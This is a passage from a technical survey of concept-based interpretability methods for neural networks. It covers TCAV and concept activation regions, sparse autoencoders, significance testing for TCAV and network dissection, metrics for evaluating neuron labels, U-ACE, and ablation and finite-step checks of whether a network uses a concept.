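Sometimes no single direction separates examples of a concept from other examples. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the four classes form clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. This arrangement can arise because the network was never trained to separate animals by stripes.

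Concept activation regions (CARs) replace the CAV with a region of activation space, found with a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. The classifier classifies a new image by how close the image's activations are to those of the positive and negative examples. The TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the concept's region.

In tests on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, the curved classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in late layers. These layers have fewer activations, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate a few hundred examples. TCAR scores also correlated more strongly than TCAV scores with the true share of each class's examples that contained the concept. The correlations for TCAR were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with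 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

The second comparison is unfair to TCAV, which is not designed to estimate how common a concept is. A bird species may always have yellow wings even though the network ignores them. The TCAR score would then be high and the TCAV score might not be, and both would be correct. Regions are a better way to detect concepts, but a TCAR score does not measure a concept's effect on the output.

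### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two activations have room for three concepts at angles of 120 degrees:

- lamp: (1, 0)
- chair: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dog: (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. But the first activation changes with all three concepts, and the second with two of them. No rotation can give each concept its own axis, because a two-dimensional space has only two axes.

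Superposition would explain why many units are polysemantic, though such units don't prove it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that units in a network with random weights can be polysemantic too.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network meant to recover the overlapping directions. It expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large set.

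1. Record the layer's activation vectors x for many inputs. They need no concept labels.
2. Compute the feature activations, z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b)), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. There are usually more features than units. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a range from twice to over 100 times as many.
3. Reconstruct the activations as x̂ = W_d z + b. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
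4. Train Wₑ, W_d and b to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ| small. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Some versions instead keep only the K largest feature activations and set the others to zero.
5. Name the features afterwards, for instance by giving a language model the inputs that activate each one most.

The penalty on z is needed to choose among feature values that reconstruct the activations equally well. In the example above, a chair of strength 2 produces the activations (−1, 1.74). The features (lamp, chair, dog) = (0, 2, 0) reconstruct this exactly, but so do (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty selects (0, 2, 0), which uses only the chair.

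Sparse autoencoders perform sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to model cells in the visual cortex. Barez and colleagues explain that conventional methods search separately for the sparse code z of each input, which is too slow for modern language models. A sparse autoencoder computes z in one step.

A learned feature has its own activation for each input, like a unit, and a direction, like a CAV. But no person chose its concept, and it may not correspond to one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists three known failures. One concept may split into several features. A general feature may not activate on inputs that a more specialised feature covers, so a "dog" feature might not activate on poodles. Concepts that often occur together may also merge into one feature.

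### Do the learned features match concepts better?

The most favourable evidence from vision models comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which compares sparse features with the original units of CLIP. It scores each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, measured with a separate image network. When 71 people compared sets of images from pairs of units, their majority choice matched this score 79% of the time.

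When an autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had units, its best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder, while the best original unit scored 0.01. In the last layer, about 90% of the features from one type of autoencoder scored higher than the original units.

The gap is probably exaggerated. The score rescales each unit's activations to the range 0 to 1 and uses them as weights, so a unit that is moderately active on every picture gets roughly the average similarity of all pictures. A feature that is inactive on most pictures avoids this. A more basic problem is that the average score changed little when Klotz and colleagues replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations.

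They used human labels instead, for bird attributes and for objects in everyday scenes. For each label, they looked for the single feature whose presence best matched it, then for the best-matching group of up to three features, counting the concept as present if any feature in the group was active. Groups did better than single features, much as combinations of units had in *Net2Vec*. Counting any active feature can reunite a concept that has split into subtypes, such as striped bellies on different species, but it can't combine a "stripes" feature with a "belly" feature, since that would require both to be active.

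On the bird attributes, every type of autoencoder performed well below linear classifiers trained on the same labels. Some information that a supervised direction captures is therefore not available in any small group of features.

Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Trained autoencoders scored much higher on this test than untrained ones, which scored near zero. Larger sets of features often responded less reliably to the edits, even where they matched the labels better, and moderate sizes gave the best balance between the two. With thousands of candidates, some features will match a label because of something that tends to appear alongside the attribute, rather than the attribute itself.

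Another limitation is that the features describe an incomplete reconstruction of the layer's activations. In the CLIP experiments, 20 active features per image reproduced 66.8% of the variance, and 50 reproduced 74.9%. A single active feature gave more coherent images but reproduced only 31.3%. A concept that seems to be missing from the features may be in the part of the activations that the reconstruction omits.

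Neither study compares all three directly. Together they suggest that sparse features are usually more specific than the original units, though the margin is uncertain, and less accurate than a supervised direction when labels for the concept are available.

### Making the choice

Single units require the least computation when surveying a convolutional layer, and their activation maps show where each one responds. Before relying on a unit's label, it is worth learning a linear combination of units for the same concept, as Fong and Vedaldi did, and dividing the single unit's IoU by the combination's. A ratio near 1 means that the unit matches the concept almost as well as the combination does. If the ratio is 0.3, most of the concept's representation lies outside the labelled unit.

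A direction is the better choice for a question about a particular concept, especially one that Broden lacks. The difference of means is the sensible default for measuring sensitivity, computed at several layers and checked for similarity to the directions for related concepts. A classifier trained for accuracy is better for detecting whether the concept is present, with a curved boundary if a straight one fails on held-out images.

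Sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concepts to test. They need many activations but no labels, and they can reveal concepts that an analyst would not have thought of. After proposing a name for a feature, the analyst can collect new examples of that concept and train an ordinary CAV on them, which tests the name on images that were not used to choose it.

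## Judging whether a result is more than chance

Any set of images yields a CAV, and every unit has some concept that best overlaps its mask, so a score from either method needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce. TCAV includes a significance test, while network dissection uses only a fixed cutoff.

### What TCAV's test covers

Kim and colleagues point out that even randomly chosen images yield a CAV, so a single TCAV score may be meaningless. They therefore keep the concept examples fixed and train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random images. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the score expected if the direction has no consistent effect. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses. They used two hypotheses, so a level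 of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

The test covers one source of error, the choice of random images. If every "CEO" example shows a suit, all 500 CAVs contain the suit, and the scores may agree very well. The test also doesn't show whether another layer or probe dataset would give the same result.

A significant result can also be tiny. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the average of 500 has a standard error of 0.0045, and an average of 0.511 passes the test. Correcting for two hypotheses is too lenient for most studies. Twenty concepts at five layers make 100 tests, so two or three would pass at 0.025 even if no concept had any effect. A Bonferroni correction for all 100 would lower the threshold to 0.0005.

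The test has a less obvious weakness, because the same concept examples appear in every run. Suppose the "concept" is just 50 random images, and each run compares them with 50 others. With the difference of means, an input's sensitivity in run j is

S_j = a − b_j,

where a is the gradient's dot product with the mean of the concept examples, and b_j is its dot product with the mean of that run's random images. Both come from the same distribution, but a stays fixed while b_j changes. If a happens to lie one standard deviation above its expected value, the sensitivity is positive in about 84% of runs, and the t-test easily rejects 0.5.

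For a meaningless concept, this long-run percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. With 500 runs, the average is significant unless it falls between about 45% and 55%, so about nine in ten meaningless concepts would pass the test on a single input. Over a whole class, the deviations from 50% partly cancel if the gradients differ between images, but with 500 runs, even a small remaining deviation can be significant.

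A stricter check is to repeat the whole procedure with a new set of random images in place of the concept examples each time. The average score for the real concept should differ clearly from the averages for these fake concepts. Ten runs for each of 50 fake concepts take no more computation than the usual 500 runs and are more informative.

### Why a steadier vector can give an unsteady score

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) work out mathematically how many random images a CAV needs. They hold the concept examples fixed, let the number of random images, N, grow, and measure variability by summing the variances of the CAV's entries.

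For CAVs from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so ten times as many images give a tenth of the variance. The proof assumes that the CAV approaches a fixed limit as N grows, and that the random images surround the average concept example in activation space and have few extreme activations. They derive similar results for support vector machines and the difference of means. The variance of a single input's sensitivity falls at the same rate, since the sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries.

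The result leaves out the variability that comes from the concept examples. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the CAV when both groups are random samples:

Cov(v) = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋,

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the activations in the two groups. Suppose both groups are equally variable and have 50 images each. Increasing the random images to 500 reduces the total variance by 45%, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only 50%. The rest comes from the 50 concept images, and only more of those can reduce it.

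Wenkmann and Garreau tested their result on image classifiers, language models, models that combine images and text, and a network that predicts income from a table of personal data. For each setting, they trained 50 CAVs with between 10 and 300 random examples and repeated the experiment ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed roughly constant in most of them, often after an initial drop.

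They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. Because these inputs share the same CAV, their signs can flip together. Suppose 70% of a class's images are clearly positive, 10% are clearly negative, and 20% are borderline. If the borderline images flip together, the score jumps between 0.7 and 0.9, and adding more images of the class does not reduce the jump.

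The variance can persist indefinitely only if some inputs have a sensitivity that approaches exactly zero. A small positive sensitivity eventually gives a stable sign, but this may take a very large sample. If the true sensitivity is 0.4 times its standard error, the sign is wrong 34% of the time. Reducing this to 2% requires a ratio of 2, which takes 25 times as many examples. An experiment that stops at 300 random images cannot distinguish a permanent plateau from such a slow decline, though the practical problem is the same in both cases.

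### Averaging runs or smoothing the vote

For a stable vector, for instance to steer a network, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible. In their comparison on the income data, this gave the least variability for a given computing time. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. With s independent runs, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/s.

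For the scores, Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend training one CAV on all the data and replacing each input's 0-or-1 contribution with the gradual one described earlier, Φ(S/τ), where τ is the standard error of the sensitivity S. An input whose sensitivity is close to zero then contributes about 0.5 instead of flipping between 0 and 1.

Their argument is easiest to follow for a single input. They model its measured sensitivity as the true value plus normally distributed noise, whose variance falls as 1/N. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.4 standard errors above zero when the CAV uses all the data. Splitting the data into five batches makes each batch's standard error √5 times larger, so the same sensitivity is only 0.4/√5 = 0.18 standard errors above zero. Their formulas give the following results over repeated samples. The last column is the average squared distance from 1, the correct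 answer for a positive sensitivity.

| Score for the input | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TCAV, one CAV | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Average of five runs | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Smooth vote matched to five runs | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Calibrated smooth vote | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The means estimate different things:

- **Plain TCAV** gives either 0 or 1 for a single input. Its mean, Φ(0.4) = 0.66, is the probability that a CAV trained on all the data gives a positive sensitivity.
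- **The five-run average** estimates the same probability for a CAV trained on only a fifth of the data, Φ(0.18) = 0.57. It is steadier, but closer to 0.5 because each CAV is noisier.
- **The matched smooth vote** is Φ(S/(2τ)) when there are five batches. It has the same mean as the five-run average but varies less, because it calculates the average vote that many random batches would give instead of drawing five.
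- **The calibrated smooth vote**, Φ(S/τ), is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured one and no prior reason to expect either sign. The 0.61 is the average of this probability over repeated samples.

None of the four is informative here. Always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25, barely higher than the error of the best one. The signal is too weak to determine the sign from these data.

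Splitting the data increases the error when the signal is stronger. With a true sensitivity of two standard errors, plain TCAV has a mean of 0.98 and a squared error of 0.02, while the five-run average has a mean of 0.81 and a squared error of 0.06. Wenkmann and Garreau judge the methods by variance alone, which favours splitting because splitting pulls the scores towards 0.5, and a score fixed at 0.5 would have no variance.

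But the model of Schnoor and colleagues divides the concept examples among the batches too, while the usual procedure, used by Kim and colleagues and by Wenkmann and Garreau, includes all the concept examples in every run. Each CAV is therefore less noisy in the usual procedure than in the model. The runs also share any error caused by the concept examples, so averaging over runs cannot remove it.

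Schnoor and colleagues extend the comparison from single inputs to whole classes. If the CAVs are normally distributed and their covariance is known, the matched smooth score has the same mean as the multi-run average and no larger variance. For an input with zero true sensitivity, the variance is about a third lower. In practice, the covariance has to be estimated, so the exact guarantee may no longer hold.

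The experiment used photographs of birds, with ten attributes as concepts, ten species as classes, and samples of 40, 160 and 400 images. For each setting, 250 new samples were drawn, and the multi-run average used five batches. Plain TCAV varied most and the matched smooth score varied least. The variance of every method fell as the sample size N grew, though generally more slowly than 1/N.

The matched smooth score ranked the concepts almost identically to the multi-run average, and the calibrated smooth score ranked them almost identically to plain TCAV. An analyst who only wants to know which concepts come first may therefore gain little from smoothing.

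The definition of the concept mattered more. Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with those from two reference CAVs. The first pooled all the birds with and without an attribute, so it partly reflected which species tend to have it. The second compared birds within each species and then averaged over species. The two could give considerably different scores for the same attribute and class. For some smoothed methods, the error relative to the second reference rose slightly with more data, because the CAV was converging on a different direction from that reference.

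On balance, one CAV with a smooth vote is the better choice when concept images are scarce, and it is cheaper. For the difference of means, τ is also easy to compute. Take the dot product of the input's gradient with the activations of every example, find the variance of these numbers in each group, and use

τ² = variance₊/n₊ + variance₋/n₋.

S must come from the same unscaled difference of means. Averaging runs is still reasonable when random images are plentiful, since each run can then be large. Either way, a report should give the number of inputs whose sensitivity is within about two standard errors of zero. If half the class is in that range, the TCAV score is weak evidence of the concept's direction of influence.

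### A chance level for network dissection

IoU measures overlap, not statistical confidence, although Bau and colleagues call it an "objective confidence score" for interpretability. An IoU of 0.2 does not mean the label has a 20% chance of being right, and the method provides no error bar.

The expected IoU of two unrelated masks is easy to approximate. If a unit's mask covers a share m of the pixels, a concept covers a share p, and the two are independent, they share mp of the pixels. The IoU is then about

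mp / (m + p − mp).

If a unit is active on m = 0.5% of pixels and a concept covers p = 5%, the intersection over union expected by chance is 0.00025/0.05475, or about 0.005. The usual cutoff of 0.04 is roughly nine times as high. For a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels, the chance level is 0.0025, and the cutoff is 16 times as high. With m fixed at 0.5%, the chance level never exceeds 0.005 for a concept of any size, so the cutoff is at least eight times the chance level.

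The formula gives only the average score for unrelated masks, so a score above it could still be due to chance. How far individual scores differ from that average depends on the number of independent observations, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. A unit's mask consists of blobs, so one chance overlap with a large object can add thousands of shared pixels.

Picking the best of 1,197 concepts makes lucky scores more likely. If an unrelated concept had a 0.1% chance of passing the cutoff, and the concepts were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be

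1 − 0.999^1197 = 70%.

Keeping the overall chance of a false match below 5% would require a chance of about 0.004% for each concept. Real concepts overlap, so the exact figures would differ, but any significance test still has to account for the search across many concepts.

The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues gives a rough baseline that accounts for the search for each unit's best-matching concept. Random combinations of units still had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original units. This shows that a score above 0.04 is weak evidence that one particular unit is special, although these detectors are not simply false positives, because a random combination still contains information about the image.

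Shuffling gives a more direct test for a specific unit. Each shuffle pairs the unit's mask for each image with the annotations of another image from the same source collection, repeats the search over all the concepts, and records the highest IoU. After 1,000 shuffles, the 50th-highest recorded value is a cutoff that only about 5% of searches would exceed by chance. This cutoff accounts for the number of concepts and the blobby shape of the masks.

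The winning IoU is also likely to be too high, because the search favours concepts whose scores happen to be overestimated. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends choosing a label on one set of data and evaluating it on another. For network dissection, one could choose the label using half the images and report the IoU on the other half.

### Guarantees and resampling

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* treats unit labelling as the reverse of training, because it searches for a label that matches a given unit rather than a network that matches given labels. This makes it possible to use results from learning theory about how well a score on a sample reflects the score on the population.

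The main theorem assumes a finite list of concepts, C, and images that are independent draws from one population. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured IoU then lies within r of its true value, where

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ).

Here n is the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.04 requires about 3,400 such images. Testing a single concept chosen in advance would require about 1,150, so searching the whole list roughly triples the data needed.

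The guarantee for the winning label is weaker, because its true IoU may be up to 2r below that of the best label. With 3,400 images, 2r is 0.08, twice the usual cutoff. Guaranteeing a label within 0.01 of the best would take about 215,000 images. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors are usually smaller.

The theorem also fits network dissection imperfectly. Its n is the number of independent images, but network dissection counts pixels, and using millions of pixels as n would give a far too optimistic margin. Broden combines five collections, so it is not a random sample from one natural population. The guarantee also does not cover a change of probe dataset, which can alter many labels.

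A second part of the work measures stability by bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original images, allowing repeats.
2. Label the unit with this dataset.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, collect labels until together they account for 95 of the 100 runs.

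The method produces a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. It needs little extra computation because it can reuse the network's activations. For CLIP-Dissect on one network, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

The table shows how often the most frequent label won, on average, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Network dissection: top label | Network dissection: labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels for 90% |
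|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

The researchers suggest that network dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of each concept. This cannot be the whole explanation, because network dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, another convolutional network. On ConvNeXt, a single run of network dissection often gave a label that most other runs did not.

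Stability is also no evidence of accuracy, because a method can make the same mistake on every resampled dataset. Network dissection was most stable on the vision transformer, but Oikarinen and colleagues had found that the method's labels described transformer units poorly. The two studies built the transformer's activation maps differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the correct label. The bound requires the correct label to be on the list and its true score to exceed every other label's by a known margin. The formula in the main text differs from the one in the proof, and both treat the 100 runs as independent, although all reuse the same original images. The bootstrap percentages help identify unstable labels, but they don't measure the probability that a label is correct.

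### Testing the scores themselves

More data does not help if the score favours the wrong labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a unit shown six pictures. It is active for the two dogs and the cat but not for the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, so the correct label is "pet".

| Label | Active images that show the concept | Concept images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
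| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The first percentage cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second cannot distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". IoU identifies the correct label because it penalises both kinds of mismatch. (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls the first percentage recall and the second precision. The paper on guarantees uses the two names the other way round.)

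*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this idea into two tests. The missing labels test removes a random half of a correct concept's labels to imitate a label that is too specific. The extra labels test adds the concept's label to random images until about twice as many have it, to imitate a label that is too general. Both changes should lower the score. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units, both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

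Five of 18 measures passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The table shows the share of real units whose score fell.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Share of active images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
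| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |

Human evaluations like that of Bau and colleagues rely on the measure that never detected extra labels, so a label can get high approval from crowd workers and still be far too general.

Most of the failures occurred because many concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 1% of the images, a measure such as accuracy depends mainly on the 99% where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. Changing the labels of a few images then hardly affects the score.

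INVERT, introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), shows the trade-off between a clear chance level and sensitivity to the label. It replaces IoU with the AUC of the unit's activations, for which chance is always 0.5, however rare the concept is. *CoSy* lists statistical significance as part of the measure. INVERT also doesn't need outlines of the concept.

But this is the "inverse AUC" that failed the missing labels test. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 dog pictures among 10,000 images, and a proposed label covers only 50 of them. The IoU is 0.5, but the AUC is still 0.9975 because the unit is inactive on nearly all the images outside the label. A label can therefore have a highly significant AUC even if it describes only half of what activates the unit.

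Evaluations that generate new pictures of a label, such as the CoSy benchmark, have a similar bias. The pictures show whether examples of the label activate the unit, but not how many other things do. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore warns against relying on these evaluations alone.

A further test used units whose correct label is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. It scored each measure on how well it ranked correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. Correlation scored 0.88 on average and IoU 0.81. Correlation probably did better because it uses the whole range of activations, while IoU reduces them to active or inactive. IoU is a sound measure for comparing labels, but a better one is available when the activations are known for every image.

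### Carrying the uncertainty into the explanation

The methods so far attach an error bar or a test to each concept separately. When an explanation combines many concepts, uncertainty about one can distort the apparent importance of the others. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called U-ACE. It focuses on cases where the images do not contain a concept or the network's activations do not represent it clearly.

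The method describes concepts in words and uses CLIP to estimate how well each word fits each image. It then proceeds in three steps.

1. For each concept, find the direction in the network's last layer whose values across the images best match CLIP's. The cosine similarity between the two lists of values, cos α, measures how well the network represents the concept.
2. For each image, let cos θ be CLIP's similarity between the image and the word. Estimate the strength of the concept as cos θ cos α, with an error of sin θ sin α.
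3. Fit a weighted sum of the concept strengths to the class's logit. The fit starts from the assumption that every weight is near zero, and it holds a weight closer to zero when the concept's average error is larger.

Suppose cos θ is 0.3 for two concepts, and the network represents the first well (cos α = 0.9) and the second poorly (cos α = 0.2). Their estimated strengths are 0.27 and 0.06, with errors of 0.42 and 0.93. If these errors were typical of all the images, the second weight would have only about 45% as much spread around zero as the first under the initial assumption. The second concept would therefore need much stronger evidence to appear important.

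Piratla and colleagues compute a mean and a variance for each weight. They rank concepts by the mean divided by the standard deviation, so a large but uncertain weight can rank below a smaller, more certain one.

In a simplified linear model, ordinary regression provably becomes rapidly less likely to rank the one relevant concept first as irrelevant concepts are added. In an experiment on pictures of cars and planes, up to 50 animal concepts were added to a list of 12 original ones. U-ACE still ranked the original concepts highly, while two other CLIP-based regression methods, O-CBM and Y-CBM, did worse as more animal concepts were added.

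They also explained a scene classifier using about 730 concepts and two probe datasets, ADE20K and Pascal. As a reference, they fitted a regression to human concept labels. The table shows how far each method's concept ranks were from the reference and how much those ranks changed between datasets. Ranks run from 0 to 1, and smaller differences are better.

| Method | Distance from reference, ADE20K | Distance from reference, Pascal | Change between datasets |
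|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| O-CBM | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Y-CBM | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| U-ACE | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Reference | – | – | 0.41 |

U-ACE did best in every column, but the reference is an unreliable standard because it changed as much between datasets as TCAV did. The comparison also ranked tied concepts alphabetically, which probably hurt TCAV because it often gives several concepts the same score. U-ACE is stable partly because it keeps uncertain weights near zero, which helps avoid false claims but can hide a concept that matters.

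Piratla and colleagues also looked for known misleading features in an ImageNet classifier, such as a door that helps it recognise a doormat. They chose 40 classes with at least one such feature and searched 2,020 words. The feature was among U-ACE's top ten concepts for 25 of the 40 classes, compared with 22 for Y-CBM and 14 for O-CBM. They checked only a few examples for false alarms, so the experiment does not show how many of the other top concepts were wrong.

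U-ACE's error estimate also doesn't account for CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP confuses two concepts and the network's activations match its scores, the estimated error will be small even though the concept has the wrong name. Piratla and colleagues list CLIP's lack of information about a concept as a source of uncertainty that future versions should include.

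## Checking that the network uses the concept

Neither an IoU score nor a TCAV score is enough to determine whether a network relies on a concept. Freiesleben sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept: the part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must change how the concept affects the prediction. Network dissection tests only the first condition. TCAV tests a weak form of the second, because its derivative measures the effect of an infinitely small step along a direction that may represent a different concept.

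### Two concepts that always occur together

Suppose a layer has two units, one for snow and one for skis. Every photograph in the probe dataset shows both snow and skis or neither, so the activations are always (1, 1) or (0, 0). The network computes the logit for "ski resort" as twice the snow activation and does not use the skis activation. The gradient of the logit with respect to the two activations is therefore (2, 0) for every image.

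The examples for "snow" and "skis" are the same photographs, so both concepts get the same CAV, (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.41 for every image, and both TCAV scores are 1. Network dissection also gives both units good scores, because each unit overlaps with its own object.

The score stays at 1 even when the correlation between skis and snow is weaker. If 90% of the photographs with skis show snow, and 10% of those without skis do, the difference of means for "skis" is (0.8, 1), and the sensitivity is still positive for every image. The score falls to zero only when snow is equally common among the positives and the negatives. For this reason, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking both groups of examples from the same class, so that the features the network properly uses for that class appear in both.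 That requires photographs of ski resorts without skis, which this dataset lacks.

Researchers can go beyond the scores and check whether the network uses a concept by removing units, moving the activations a finite distance along the CAV, or changing the concept in the input. The table shows how each check applies to a photograph with snow and skis.

| Change | Activations | Logit |
|---|---|---|
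| None | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Set the ski unit to zero | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Set the snow unit to zero | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Move 1.41 backwards along either CAV | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Edit the skis out of the photograph | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Edit the snow out of the photograph | (0, 1) | 0 |

Taking a finite step gives the same wrong result as TCAV because it follows the same direction. Removing units gives the right answer, but only because each concept has its own unit. Editing the photograph would work however the layer represented the two concepts, so it is the strongest check, but it usually takes the most work.

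### Removing units

To remove a unit, researchers set its output to zero for every image, without retraining the network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes this experiment on an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some classes will do badly by chance, but removing random directions did less damage by the same measure.

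Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. He puts the average loss in accuracy for a class at around 8% and expects that removing all 37 "airplane" units from a ResNet would barely affect how well it recognizes airplanes. But groups of units can matter much more than single ones. In the AlexNet, removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference. The experimenters chose these groups by the damage they caused, not by their labels, so Freiesleben's prediction about units that share a label remains untested.

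In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed larger groups from a VGG-16 scene classifier, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a class in the training images, then removed groups of them and measured the effect on other images. For "ski resort", they tested whether the network could tell that class from all other scenes. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test, compared with 0.27% among all 365 classes.

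| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The pattern held for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for each class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6 points.

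This is strong evidence that the network depends on a few units for each class. It is weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct, because the labels weren't used to choose the units. The "snow" unit, for example, might matter because it responds to any large white area. If removing a unit has no effect, that is also hard to interpret, since a network with six lamp units may perform as well with five.

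The experiments on image generators test the labels more directly. Bau and colleagues took a network that generates pictures of churches and used IoU to find the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Removing those units reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

Bau and colleagues also forced the 20 best "door" units to high activations at chosen positions. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. The labels alone were enough to identify units with the predicted effect. However, nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also help draw trees. A classifier might behave differently, because a generator's units help produce the object instead of responding to it.

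### Moving a finite distance along the CAV

A derivative can be misleading if the output curves. A logit that rises slightly at first and then falls has a positive derivative, even if adding a realistic amount of the concept lowers it. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, therefore take a step of fixed length α along the CAV, v, and measure the change in the probability of the class:

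s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x)).

They tested this on a network that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes. They had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. For each test image, they then changed the contrast itself by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. The table shows, for four layers from early to late, how often each score correctly ranked two images by sensitivity to contrast, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

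| Layer | Finite step | TCAV's derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b | 91% | 70% |

Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV's derivative does no better than chance on single images, with a rank correlation of −0.09 compared with 0.85 for the finite step. Those figures match the earliest of the four layers, where the derivative did worst. In the other three, it was mediocre but clearly informative.

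Step length may not explain the difference either. When they raised α from 0.1 to 10, the average change in probability grew a hundredfold, from 0.00002 to 0.002, as it would if the network were linear over that range. Even with the smallest step, the finite-step score ordered 81% of pairs correctly at the earliest layer. The difference more likely arose because they computed TCAV's sensitivity as a cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradient, while both the finite-step score and the true effect were changes in probability.

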